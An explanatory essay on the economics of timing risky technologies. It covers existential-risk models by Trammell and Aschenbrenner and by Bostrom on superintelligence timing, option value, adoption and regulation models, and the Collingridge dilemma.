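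Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect more advanced technology to be safer because it makes people richer. A rich society gains less from extra consumption and has more to lose, so it is willing to pay more for safety. In their model, the hazard rate first rises as people adopt dangerous technologies without much protection, then falls as they spend more on reducing the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the economic theory that pollution rises and then falls as countries develop.

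The hazard falls fast enough to give humanity some chance of surviving indefinitely only if extra consumption loses its value quickly as people get richer. Economists measure how quickly with a parameter, γ, which must be above 1 here. If it is 1 or less, a catastrophe is certain eventually, even under the policy the model treats as optimal. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, a fairly standard estimate.

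They then simulate a world like ours, with a hazard of 0.1 percent a year today that starts to fall in about 25 years. In that world, the chance of long-term survival from today is about 65 percent. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points, though the gain would be larger if today's hazard were higher.

### When progress itself is dangerous

The argument for speed is weaker when the danger comes from developing new technology rather than from having it. If each of ten experiments has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of surviving all ten is about 90 percent whether they take one year or ten, so doing them faster doesn't make a catastrophe less likely and could make it happen sooner.

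Speed can change the total risk if the experiments affect one another. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the hazard rate proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. When ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the hazard rate but halves the time it lasts, so the total risk stays the same. Moving faster lowers the total risk if ζ is below 1 and raises it if ζ is above 1. The exponent might be above 1 because people who do two risky experiments at once have less time to notice mistakes.

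Safety policy can make faster progress less dangerous even when ζ is above 1. Faster progress raises the hazard rate, which gives people more reason to spend on protection, and some protection covers many experiments at once. For example, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens helps guard against accidents at every laboratory. Other protection, such as safety equipment, has to be provided separately for each laboratory. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume the first kind in their model, and they acknowledge that the model overstates this advantage of speed.

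In a newer version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is "typically positive and may easily be high". A passage reproduced in *Strategy* (2026), by the business newsletter 2PM, adds that there can be a limit to how fast it is safe to go if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the speed of experimentation, though the safest rate stays above zero as long as existing technology poses any risk. A safest rate above zero could still be higher or lower than the current rate.

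### Which argument applies?

The two arguments make different assumptions about what happens to safety while a technology is delayed. Under the basic rule, safety research continues during the delay and the step risk keeps falling. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, faster progress speeds up everything that affects the hazard, including protective technology, so slowing progress slows protection too.

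They give a counterexample in which the hazard rate is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor, 1/(1 + *t*)², which falls over time at the same rate however fast technology advances. If technology grows like the square root of 1 + *t*, the total hazard over all time is 2 and the chance of survival is 14 percent. If it grows like (1 + *t*) to the power of 1.5, the total hazard is infinite and catastrophe is certain. Freezing technology at its starting level is the safest of the three, with a 37 percent chance of survival.

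Real delays fall somewhere between these cases. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, setting all technology back by a year today would lower the chance of survival by about 0.07 percentage points. In the basic example, one year of safety research cuts the step risk from 20 to 17.4 percent. If both figures were right, a one-year delay would be well worth it even if it held back every other technology too. But if the delay also stopped the safety research, it would lower the chance of survival by 0.07 points without reducing the step risk.

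Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that delaying one dangerous technology is different from slowing all of them. In their model, a ban on a risky production process counts as safety policy, which is one of the things that make growth safe. They warn that their results assume policymakers balance safety and consumption well, and they cite work arguing that governments spend far too little on preventing existential catastrophes.

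Advanced AI is harder to classify, because it is a dangerous technology that could also speed up many others. A pause limited to the most capable models would let researchers keep using existing AI to work on vaccines or AI safety. A pause that also took away those tools would be closer to slowing all technology, and would need a larger reduction in step risk to justify it.

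## How should delayed benefits be weighed against a lower risk of catastrophe?

How much risk to accept for earlier benefits depends largely on whose interests count. The *impersonal view* includes possible future people whose existence depends on the choice. On that view, extinction would destroy almost everything of value, and a few years' delay would lose very little by comparison. The *person-affecting view* counts only people who exist now or will exist whatever anyone decides. Many of them would die during a long delay, so this view gives more reason to accept some risk to get the technology sooner.

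In the earlier example, the background hazard is 0.2 percent a year, and the step risk starts at 20 percent and halves every five years. If the only aim is for humanity to survive, the best wait is 19 years. But about 0.75 percent of the world's population dies each year, mostly from disease and old age. If the technology would prevent all those deaths, and only people alive today count, the hazard of waiting rises to 0.95 percent a year. The best wait is then about eight years, when the step risk is 6.4 percent, compared with 1.4 percent after 19 years.

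### Counting future generations

Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that even a very long delay can be worthwhile on the impersonal view if it lowers existential risk. He begins with an estimate that seems to favor haste. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would mean losing more than ten trillion potential lives.

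Galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity could use their resources for one billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1 percent of them, while extinction would lose them all. Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years.

The enormous population figures make no difference to this result, because delay and extinction are both losses from the same future. The result depends on how long that future would last. If humanity faced an existential hazard of 0.1 percent every year, it could expect to survive for only 1,000 years, and reducing the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth roughly ten years of delay. Discounting future welfare has a similar effect. Bostrom thinks his argument still holds with some discounting, but at a rate of 1 percent a year, the same reduction is worth only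 about one year of delay.

The argument also assumes that future lives would be worth living, and that a world with more such lives is better. Someone who accepts all this still shouldn't wait ten million years, because the background hazard would almost certainly cause a catastrophe first. They should use the basic rule to find the date that gives humanity the best chance of survival.

### Counting people alive today

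About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.75 percent of a world population of 8.3 billion. Suppose a technology would end all those deaths. Counting only lives, a one-year delay breaks even if it cuts the risk of extinction by 0.75 percentage points. In the example above, the first year of waiting cuts the risk by 2.6 points, so it is easily worth it.

The break-even point is lower if the technology prevents fewer deaths or extends lives by less. If it prevented half of all deaths, a year's delay would only need to cut the risk by 0.375 percentage points. If it prevented all deaths but the people it saved gained only ten years each, while extinction would take an average of 40 years from each person, the break-even point measured in years of life would be about 0.19 points.

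Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* assumes a much larger gain. Its simplest model compares deploying superintelligence immediately with never deploying it. Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left to live. With it, rejuvenation medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, deploying it raises life expectancy when

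(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent. Bostrom calls the 1,400-year figure conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infectious diseases.

The choice between now and never makes high risks look more acceptable than they are, because people could also wait for superintelligence to become safer. Bostrom's next model lets them. Let *p*₀ be the risk today, *r* the continuous rate at which safety research reduces it, *m*₀ the yearly death rate now (1/40) and *m*₁ the death rate after a successful deployment (1/1,400). The wait that maximises life expectancy is

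*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If this is zero or negative, people should go ahead at once. Otherwise they should wait until the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*). When safety research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, that level is 18.6 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent, they would wait 9.4 years, but if it starts at 5 percent, they wouldn't wait at all. This is close to the basic rule, except that the background hazard is now each person's own risk of dying.

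These dates would hardly change if we assumed even longer lives. Even if people never died after a successful deployment, they should still wait for the risk to fall to 19.2 percent, because they would lose all of that extra life if the deployment went wrong.

### Discounting, quality of life and risk aversion

Bostrom then discounts future years of life, usually by 3 percent a year, because many people care less about years in the distant future. At that rate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today, and a life expectancy of 40 years is worth about 18. This lowers the highest acceptable risk of catastrophe in the choice between now and never from 97 to 44 percent.

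Life after superintelligence might also be better. If each year were twice as good, the limit would go back up to 72 percent.

Finally, most people would refuse a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them. Bostrom represents this with a function in which each extra year of life adds less value than the one before. He uses a curvature of 0.26, which is typical in health economics. (A curvature of zero would mean every year is equally valuable.) Valuing life this way lowers the limit to 61 percent.

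The table gives the best delays from Bostrom's models when people can choose the date. Each column keeps the assumptions of the columns to its left.

| Initial risk | Yearly fall in risk | Life expectancy only | 3% discounting | Life twice as good | Risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | No wait | 1.1 years |
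| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 1.9 years | 2.3 years |
| 50% | 0% | No wait | Never deploy | No wait | No wait |
| 50% | 1% | No wait | 29 years | No wait | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 80% | 1% | 14.3 years | 76 years | 27 years | 32 years |

When safety improves quickly, the best wait is similar under all four sets of assumptions. When it improves by only 1 percent a year, the best wait depends heavily on people's values. Someone facing a 50 percent risk might deploy at once or wait 29 years, depending on whether they discount the future.

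A higher discount rate can lengthen or shorten the wait, depending on how much superintelligence improves life. If life afterward is no better than now, discounting makes the extra centuries of life less valuable, so people have less reason to hurry. If life becomes much better, impatient people want the improvement to start sooner. With a 50 percent risk of catastrophe that falls by 10 percent a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent lengthens the wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years if life stays the same, but shortens it from 7.7 to 5.7 years if life becomes twice as good.

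Deploying superintelligence on the best date in these models can still be very dangerous. With all three complications included, if the risk starts at 50 percent, the best wait is 8.4 years, and the risk at deployment is about 21 percent. If the risk starts at 80 percent, the best wait is 32 years, and the risk at deployment is 58 percent.

The models also exaggerate how many people would die during a short delay. A constant death rate of one in 40 a year gives the right average lifespan, but it implies about 570,000 deaths a day, more than three times the real number. Most people alive today are fairly young and won't die for decades. Since rejuvenation would help everyone who was still alive, the harm from delay depends on how many people die before it arrives. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, using the real death rate of 0.75 percent a year in Bostrom's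 formula gives a best wait of about 11 years instead of eight months. The true figure would be somewhat lower because today's population will get older during the wait, but still much longer than eight months.

In Bostrom's more detailed model, safety research speeds up once a finished system exists, which favours a short pause at that point.

### When the benefit is wealth

Superintelligence might make people much richer without making them live longer. The economist Charles Jones models this case in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), where society decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the best time to stop is highly sensitive to how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

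Suppose AI raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent a year, with a 1 percent risk of extinction each year, and people can stop at any time and keep what they have gained. Another year with AI is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption. Suppose that ratio is six today. It rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them. How fast it rises depends on the curvature of utility, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call γ.

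| Curvature (γ) | Time to run the AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

With a curvature of 1, people would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer, but with a curvature of 2, they would stop after less than five years. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) has a similar result. A planner tolerates very little existential risk when the curvature is above 1, however much AI speeds up growth, but tolerates much more when it is 1 or below, especially if growth is fast.

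Jones found that the risk worth taking is much greater if AI also lowers mortality. The benefit and the risk are then both measured in years of life, and becoming richer does not make an extra year less valuable. Bostrom uses estimates of 0.15 to 0.35 for the curvature for length of life, which measures how quickly additional years lose value, whereas economists often use about 1.5 for consumption. The case for accepting a large risk of extinction therefore depends much more on AI curing ageing and disease than on it making people rich.

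Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* makes a similar comparison for science as a whole. In its estimate, the benefits and harms would break even if science raised the average annual risk of death by 0.132 percentage points, or about 11 million extra deaths a year at today's population.

Clancy took estimates of the danger from a tournament in which experts and skilled forecasters estimated the risk of engineered pandemics, among other things. The returns to science are strongly positive unless one counts the chance that such a pandemic would end civilisation. In that case, whether they are still positive depends on whose forecasts one believes, since they differed a great deal, and on how much one values the long-run future.

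### Should future people count?

Many readers were surprised that Bostrom, who helped make existential risk a serious subject, had written a paper that leaves out future generations. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that the paper mostly favours rushing towards superintelligence. Bostrom says that he is exploring only one perspective and leaves the impersonal one, which would count future generations, for future work. Haggstrom calls this a "deniability clause" and argues that Bostrom is responsible for choosing which perspective to publish first, because superintelligence might arrive before the other analysis is published.

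Haggstrom is particularly alarmed that the paper sometimes favours immediate deployment at a 95 percent risk of catastrophe. It does so only when there is no discounting and safety never improves. With 3 percent discounting, it recommends never deploying in the same case.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, made a more general objection in the forum's discussion of Bostrom's paper. He compared the person-affecting view to that of someone who wants to avoid death and doesn't mind killing other people to do it. He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably be extinct.

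In answer to an earlier comment, Bostrom had said that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct or that he endorses it overall. He suggested that it might be one part of a more plausible view, or one group in a "moral parliament" where different moral theories bargain. In reply to Habryka, he said that governments act more as if they want to benefit their current citizens than as if they want to benefit all possible future people equally. For example, they spend far less on preventing climate change than on amenities for people alive now.

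Habryka agreed that governments do not treat future people equally, but said this is very different from not caring about extinction at all. He suggested asking politicians how bad it would be if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died. Nearly all would call it a catastrophe. On a strict person-affecting view that counts only welfare, universal infertility would be bad only if it made existing people's lives worse.

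Habryka seems right about this, and even a modest concern for future people can change the best date a lot. One commenter tested this by assuming that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the risk of extinction starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the best date in Bostrom's model, without discounting, is about nine years away. Deploying then carries a 32 percent risk and gives people a life expectancy of 774 years. If they would accept a tenth less, or almost 700 years, they could wait about 22 years and halve the risk to 16 percent.

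Another commenter used one of Bostrom's footnotes to show what the models leave out. Bostrom notes there that the risk of catastrophe can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The simplest model therefore doesn't distinguish between a 97 percent chance that everybody dies and a policy that is certain to kill 97 percent of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the policy monstrous, but it would leave survivors who can have children.

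Bostrom replied that his simplest model shows only when deployment would raise life expectancy, and was never meant to show what risk is acceptable. He also said there may be a moral difference between killing randomly chosen people and allowing technological progress to continue, though his models do not include it.

### Consent, age and other ways to save lives

Bostrom compares deploying superintelligence to risky surgery, but a surgeon would normally ask the patient first. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in the discussion of Bostrom's paper that the analysis leaves out the patient's preferences. People may want their children to have happy lives, or want the world not to end, or want to live in a world they understand. Haggstrom thinks most people would dismiss the idea of accepting a substantial risk of extinction in exchange for a thousand-year life. He argues that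 AI developers should at least have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

Bostrom answers that one can work out the consequences of different dates without settling who should choose between them, just as analysing a patient's options can help the patient decide. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but the comparison with surgery still fails, because a patient who refuses an operation avoids its risks, while someone who votes against superintelligence would die with everyone else if it went wrong. Some people would not consent to a long delay either, including people with fatal diseases who would rather take the chance.

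Older people have less reason to wait than younger people. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. By Bostrom's formula, without discounting, someone with eight years left to live should want superintelligence immediately, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years. Poor and sick people also have less to lose and more to gain. Bostrom notes that giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore favour an earlier date.

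One could object that old people have already had their share of life, while an early catastrophe would deprive the young of theirs. Bostrom considers the view that living much beyond 70 adds little value, and accepts that it would make the optimal delay significantly longer. But he thinks people find this view plausible mainly because old age now involves illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it isn't evidence of how much risk they may impose on the young to extend them.

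Many old people would not want to impose that risk anyway, because they care about their grandchildren. Bostrom replies that young people also care about their parents and grandparents, so these concerns might roughly cancel out. Haggstrom notes that this reply covers only relatives who are already alive.

Several commenters complained that Bostrom's main models treat superintelligence as the only way to live much longer. A delay deprives people only of benefits they cannot get another way, so if existing AI or ordinary medical research could slow ageing, people would lose less by waiting for superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine or in cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) would favour a later date. In his example, if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years without superintelligence,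 waiting 50 years would carry no more risk of death than waiting less than ten years does now.

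## Is it worth waiting to learn how dangerous a technology is?

Waiting can be worthwhile even if it makes a technology no safer, because people may find out in the meantime whether it is dangerous. The gain from keeping a decision open until people know more is called *option value*. It matters when one of the choices cannot be undone.

Economists first worked out the value of waiting to learn for forests and wild land. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would permanently destroy public forests. Planners who kept the forests could still build the road later. Henry proved that planners who replace an uncertain value with its average will make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind risk. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental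 costs is often a reason to restrict the activity that causes them.

### A two-period example

Suppose a new technology has a 20 percent chance of being harmful. In each of two periods, it is worth 10 to society if harmless and −30 if harmful. Once people adopt it, they cannot get rid of it.

Suppose people are deciding whether to adopt a technology that they could not later abandon. There is an 80% chance that it is harmless and gives them a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, and a 20% chance that it is harmful and gives them a loss of 30 in each. If they adopt it immediately, they can expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 per period, or 4 in total, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would favor going ahead. But suppose researchers will know by the start of the second period whether the technology is harmful. If people wait, they get nothing in the first period, then adopt the technology only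 if it is harmless, which has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8. By waiting, they lose 2 in the first period and gain 6 in the second, a net gain of 4.

Four times out of five, people who wait will discover that they could have gone ahead safely, but waiting was still the right decision given what they knew.

The advantage disappears if people can undo the adoption, or if they would learn nothing by waiting:

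| Situation | Adopt now | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption is permanent, and researchers learn the truth | 4 | 8 |
| People can undo adoption, and researchers learn the truth | 10 | 8 |
| Adoption is permanent, and researchers learn nothing | 4 | 2 |

In the second row, people use the technology for one period and drop it if it turns out to be harmful, so they get the same information without waiting for it. In the third row, people who wait face the same gamble one period later. Fisher (1997) explains in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that postponing a decision has value only if the decision-maker expects to learn something and will still be able to act on it.

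Most real cases are somewhere in between. If researchers might miss the harm, waiting is worthwhile in this example only if their chance of finding it is more than one in three. If they are sure to find it but adoption might be reversible, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of getting stuck with a harmful technology is more than one in three.

Waiting can also do permanent damage. OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of climate change, where postponing action avoids unrecoverable spending but lets warming build up. Even in theory, the case for caution fails when people are very unwilling to accept less now in exchange for more later, according to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*.

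There is little evidence on how large option value is in practice. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value mattered much less than getting the ordinary costs and benefits right. But in a survey of only 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the cost of committing before learning more was over three quarters of what people would pay for the improvement. Another study suggested that postponing genetically modified crops in Europe had some option value.

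### Learning as time passes

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) applies this reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one, such as generative AI, whose productivity grows faster. The new technology might lead to a disaster, which would damage every sector using the technology and leave some of them unable to switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will happen, but the longer people go without one, the less likely it becomes.

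In their numerical example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20 percent. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half the sectors using the new technology would then be stuck with it, and the yearly damage would be between one and five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2 percent a year and the new one by either 2.6 or 3.8 percent. With these numbers, their formula gives the following shares of sectors that should have switched, as long as no disaster has happened.

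| Year | Chance a disaster is still coming | Sectors switched, 2.6% growth | Sectors switched, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 13% | 0% | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption is gradual because sectors differ in how much damage they would suffer. A sector should switch once its extra output outweighs the expected loss from getting stuck, so the sectors with the least to lose go first. Adoption speeds up partly because each time the chance of disaster halves, a sector can tolerate roughly twice as much damage, so later falls bring in many more sectors than earlier ones did. It also speeds up because the new technology's advantage over the old one grows every year.

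The more productive technology takes longer to spread through the economy. The first sectors adopt it sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, but the last ones wait almost 60 years instead of about 40. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons. First, they assume a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, for example because better AI produces more convincing disinformation. Second, when a technology grows quickly, most of its benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay loses only a small part of them.

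The exact dates deserve little weight. With a discount rate of 4 percent, the total discounted harm from being stuck with the technology forever is 71 times the first year's net damage if that damage grows by 2.6 percent a year, and 500 times if it grows by 3.8 percent. As the growth rate approaches the discount rate, this multiple goes to infinity and the best level of adoption falls to zero. The result also holds only if the damage is larger than the benefits. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse.

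A more serious problem is that Acemoglu and Lensman assume people learn how dangerous the technology is at the same rate however widely they use it. They defend this as a simplification, since people can often recognise misuse before a technology is in full use. That is reasonable for a technology in limited use. But in the slower-growing case, no sector uses the technology for 18 years, and the chance of a disaster still falls from 20 to 9 percent because none has happened, which would be weak evidence about a technology that nobody was using.

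### Learning from use

The case for delay can reverse if people discover harms only by using the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) studies a two-period model in which wider adoption in the first period makes people more likely to notice any harm before the second.

The earlier example shows how this works. Suppose a share *x* of society adopts the technology in the first period, and the chance of discovering any harm is also *x*. If no harm comes to light, everyone else adopts it in the second period. When adoption is permanent, the total value is

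2 + 8*x* − 6*x*²

Waiting is now worth only 2, because nobody learns anything, while full adoption is still worth 4. The best choice is for two thirds of society to adopt, which is worth about 4.7. A smaller trial would be more likely to miss the harm, and a larger one would leave more people stuck with it.

A trial can be worthwhile even when the technology looks bad on average. In the example, if people could learn nothing from adopting the technology, nobody should adopt it when the chance of harm is above 25 percent. Because they can learn from it, about 43 percent of society should still try it when the chance is 28 percent. If people can also undo the adoption, everyone should try it as long as the chance of harm is below 40 percent.

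Gans calls the two ways of learning how dangerous a technology is "lab learning" and "learning by doing". Lab learning works well when a technology behaves in use much as it did in tests, which is why regulators can require tests of drugs and building materials before anyone sells them. It works less well when the harm depends on how people respond. For instance, a test might show that generative AI makes pupils less motivated but miss the new ways of learning that develop over several years. A new social media algorithm might seem harmless in a short trial but change people's behaviour once everyone uses it.

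The disagreement with Acemoglu and Lensman is mostly about where evidence comes from. Evidence that researchers can get without widespread use favours waiting when adoption is hard to undo. If evidence comes only from use, a complete delay produces none. If adoption is easy to undo, neither model gives a reason to wait for information about a technology that looks worthwhile on average.

Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which people can observe and then respond to. The argument is much weaker for a catastrophe that would kill everyone, because nobody would be left to use what was learned. Limited use might still reveal warning signs, but only if small failures come before the large one.

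### What kind of rule should a regulator use?

In these two models, the regulator sees the same evidence as everyone else. But an AI company usually knows more about its models than the government does, and it may want to go further than is good for society. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, look for the rule that works best in the worst case, when the regulator doesn't know what the developer might learn or how quickly.

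One paper finds that the regulator should charge the developer a fixed fee for taking part and set a hard cap on how far development can go. Below the cap, the developer pays nothing extra for going further. This resembles a "regulatory sandbox", in which firms can test new products within set limits.

Suppose a technology is worth 10 to both society and its developer if it is harmless, but if it is harmful, society loses 30 and the developer loses only 10. The developer will want to continue as long as it thinks the chance of harm is below 50 percent, while the regulator would want to stop at 25 percent. If the developer privately learns that the chance is 60 percent, it will stop by itself, and the regulator would agree, so it is useful to leave the developer free to react to bad news. But if it learns that the chance is 40 percent, it will continue when the regulator would have stopped.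 The cap limits the damage in that case.

A tax that rises steadily with the amount of research may not be enough to protect society from rare and extreme harms, such as a pandemic caused by biotechnology. A developer may see nothing wrong for a long time and become just confident enough to keep paying the tax. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, without a cap, society's expected loss can be unlimited. A tax that becomes steep enough can also protect society, but only because it works much like a cap.

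If the regulator learns too, the cap should change with the regulator's own beliefs. The cap will then sometimes hold back a developer that has good evidence of safety but can't prove it. The regulator can reduce this problem by hiring experts able to check the evidence.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) assume that people can learn about a technology both by scaling it up and by waiting. The rule that performs best in the worst case is then an adaptive speed limit, which caps how much a developer can scale up in each period and changes as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the limit at the pace it would choose if it controlled the technology directly. Developers can go slower, and society gains when they do, because anything worrying enough to slow a developer should worry society even more.

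A regulator may announce a strict rule and later prefer to change it, and a developer that expects this can adjust its behaviour to influence the new rule. The adaptive speed limit avoids this problem. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, of the rules with the best worst-case guarantee, it is the only one the regulator would still want to follow later, whatever had happened in the meantime. They leave open where the limit should be, who should set it and how to enforce it.

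They also discuss a 2023 open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training AI models more powerful than GPT-4. With hindsight they think the letter was premature, because stronger models have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. What people learned is a good reason, since a pause would have cut off that learning. The lack of harm is a weaker reason, because a precaution that turns out to be unnecessary may still have been sensible, and if the main danger is a rare catastrophe, a few years without one are limited evidence of safety.

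### A fixed date or a response to evidence?

A rule that responds to evidence has a clear advantage if nobody knows when the evidence will arrive. Suppose the technology in the two-period example will be useful for ten years, with the same yearly gains and losses, and adoption is permanent. A study will show whether it is harmful, and is equally likely to take one year or five.

| Rule | Expected value |
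|---|---|
| Adopt now | 20 |
| Decide after one year, with or without a result | 45 |
| Decide after five years | 40 |
| Decide as soon as the study is finished | 56 |

With the one-year date, people might adopt the technology before they know the study's result, and the five-year date wastes four years if the study finishes early. A fixed date would work as well as the last rule if everyone knew when the result would arrive. Acemoglu and Lensman can recommend barring the most dangerous uses until a set date partly because people in their model learn at a known rate.

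If evidence of a technology's dangers comes only from use, the regulator should not ban it completely while waiting for that evidence. It could cap the rollout and raise the cap as results come in. Without results, the cap should stay where it is. The regulator should collect or check the evidence itself instead of relying on the developer's confidence.

A rule based on danger instead of dates makes the length of the delay uncertain. In a scenario from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a government promises both to cap monthly risk and to limit the delay to 12 months. It can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as the paper's central assumption. If the research is less productive than that, the government will have to break one of them, so it should decide in advance which takes priority.

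The evidence may also never arrive. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* gives a general rule: stop waiting once further delay would lose more value than people can expect to gain from what they would learn. In the ten-year example, if the study has no result after one year, adopting the technology without one is worth 18, and waiting is better only if the result will arrive within about seven years and nine months of the start. A regulator should therefore set dates for reviewing whether the study is still likely to finish in time.

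## Can delay help when a technology is hard to judge early and hard to change late?

Evidence about a technology's dangers is only useful if people can still act on it. The British scholar David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that they often can't. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but people don't know enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are obvious, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). People now call this the Collingridge dilemma.

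Slowing the spread of a new technology gives people more time to judge it while it is still easy to change. Whether this helps depends on what makes the technology hard to change and how people discover its harms.

### How a technology becomes entrenched

Collingridge used the term *entrenchment* for the process by which a technology becomes hard to change. Once technologies have spread, they come to depend on one another, and each then continues along its path "like a train on a track" (Liebert and Schmidt, *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, 2010).

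One of Collingridge's case studies was electricity supply. Planners had to decide how many power stations to build long before they knew how much electricity people would want. A shortage seemed much worse than spare capacity, so they forecast demand generously and built large central power stations to meet it. Consumers adjusted to the plentiful supply, demand rose, and the forecasts seemed to have been right. Collingridge called this the "hedging circle" because, by hedging against a shortage, planners helped create the demand they had allowed for.

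The system gets harder to change with each cycle. If a large power station closes early, its owners lose most of what they spent on it. Households buy electric heaters and get used to them. Utilities and their engineers come to depend on building more large power stations. Saving energy or generating it locally seems risky, because planners judge every alternative by what would happen if it failed to meet the forecast.

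Competition can entrench a technology too. Genus and Stirling explain that when rival firms or countries all expect the same future, they compete to reach it first and stop exploring alternatives.

### Keeping decisions cheap to correct

Collingridge followed the philosopher Karl Popper in expecting people to make mistakes. He wanted them to choose technologies whose mistakes they could find quickly and fix cheaply, instead of relying on better prediction. He called the cost of fixing a mistaken decision its *control cost*.

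Suppose electricity planners expect demand to grow by 7 percent a year, but it grows by only 2 percent. If power stations take ten years to build, the planners will end up with 61 percent more capacity than they need. If power stations take two years, the excess will be only 10 percent, and the planners can order fewer stations next time. The same forecasting error is much easier to correct when stations are quick to build.

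Collingridge's warning signs were long lead times, large units, high capital costs and a need for specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. Large units may be cheaper to run if everything goes well, so avoiding them to stay flexible can cost money. He also wanted people to keep several options open and to continue monitoring entrenched technologies.

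Some AI models are easier to correct than others. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change or withdraw it. If the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can keep a copy, and nobody can recall every copy. Even a model on the company's servers gets harder to withdraw once hospitals and banks have built their systems around it.

### When does slower adoption help?

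Suppose another million people start using a harmful technology each year, and moving each of them to something else would cost $1,000. At this rate of adoption, people will discover the harm after eight years. The table shows what happens if the government halves the rate, depending on how people discover the harm.

| Adoption | What reveals the harm | Year of discovery | Users by then | Cost of moving them | Total exposure |
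|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Any of the three below | 8 | 8 million | $8 billion | 32 million person-years |
| Half speed | Eight years of research | 8 | 4 million | $4 billion | 16 million person-years |
| Half speed | 32 million person-years of use | 11.3 | 5.7 million | $5.7 billion | 32 million person-years |
| Half speed | Eight million people using it at once | 16 | 8 million | $8 billion | 64 million person-years |

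Slower adoption halves the cost if researchers can find the harm without waiting for more people to use the technology. It helps less if the evidence comes from accumulated experience, as with a rare side effect of a drug. If the harm appears only in wide use, as traffic jams do, people face the same cost eight years later, after twice as much exposure.

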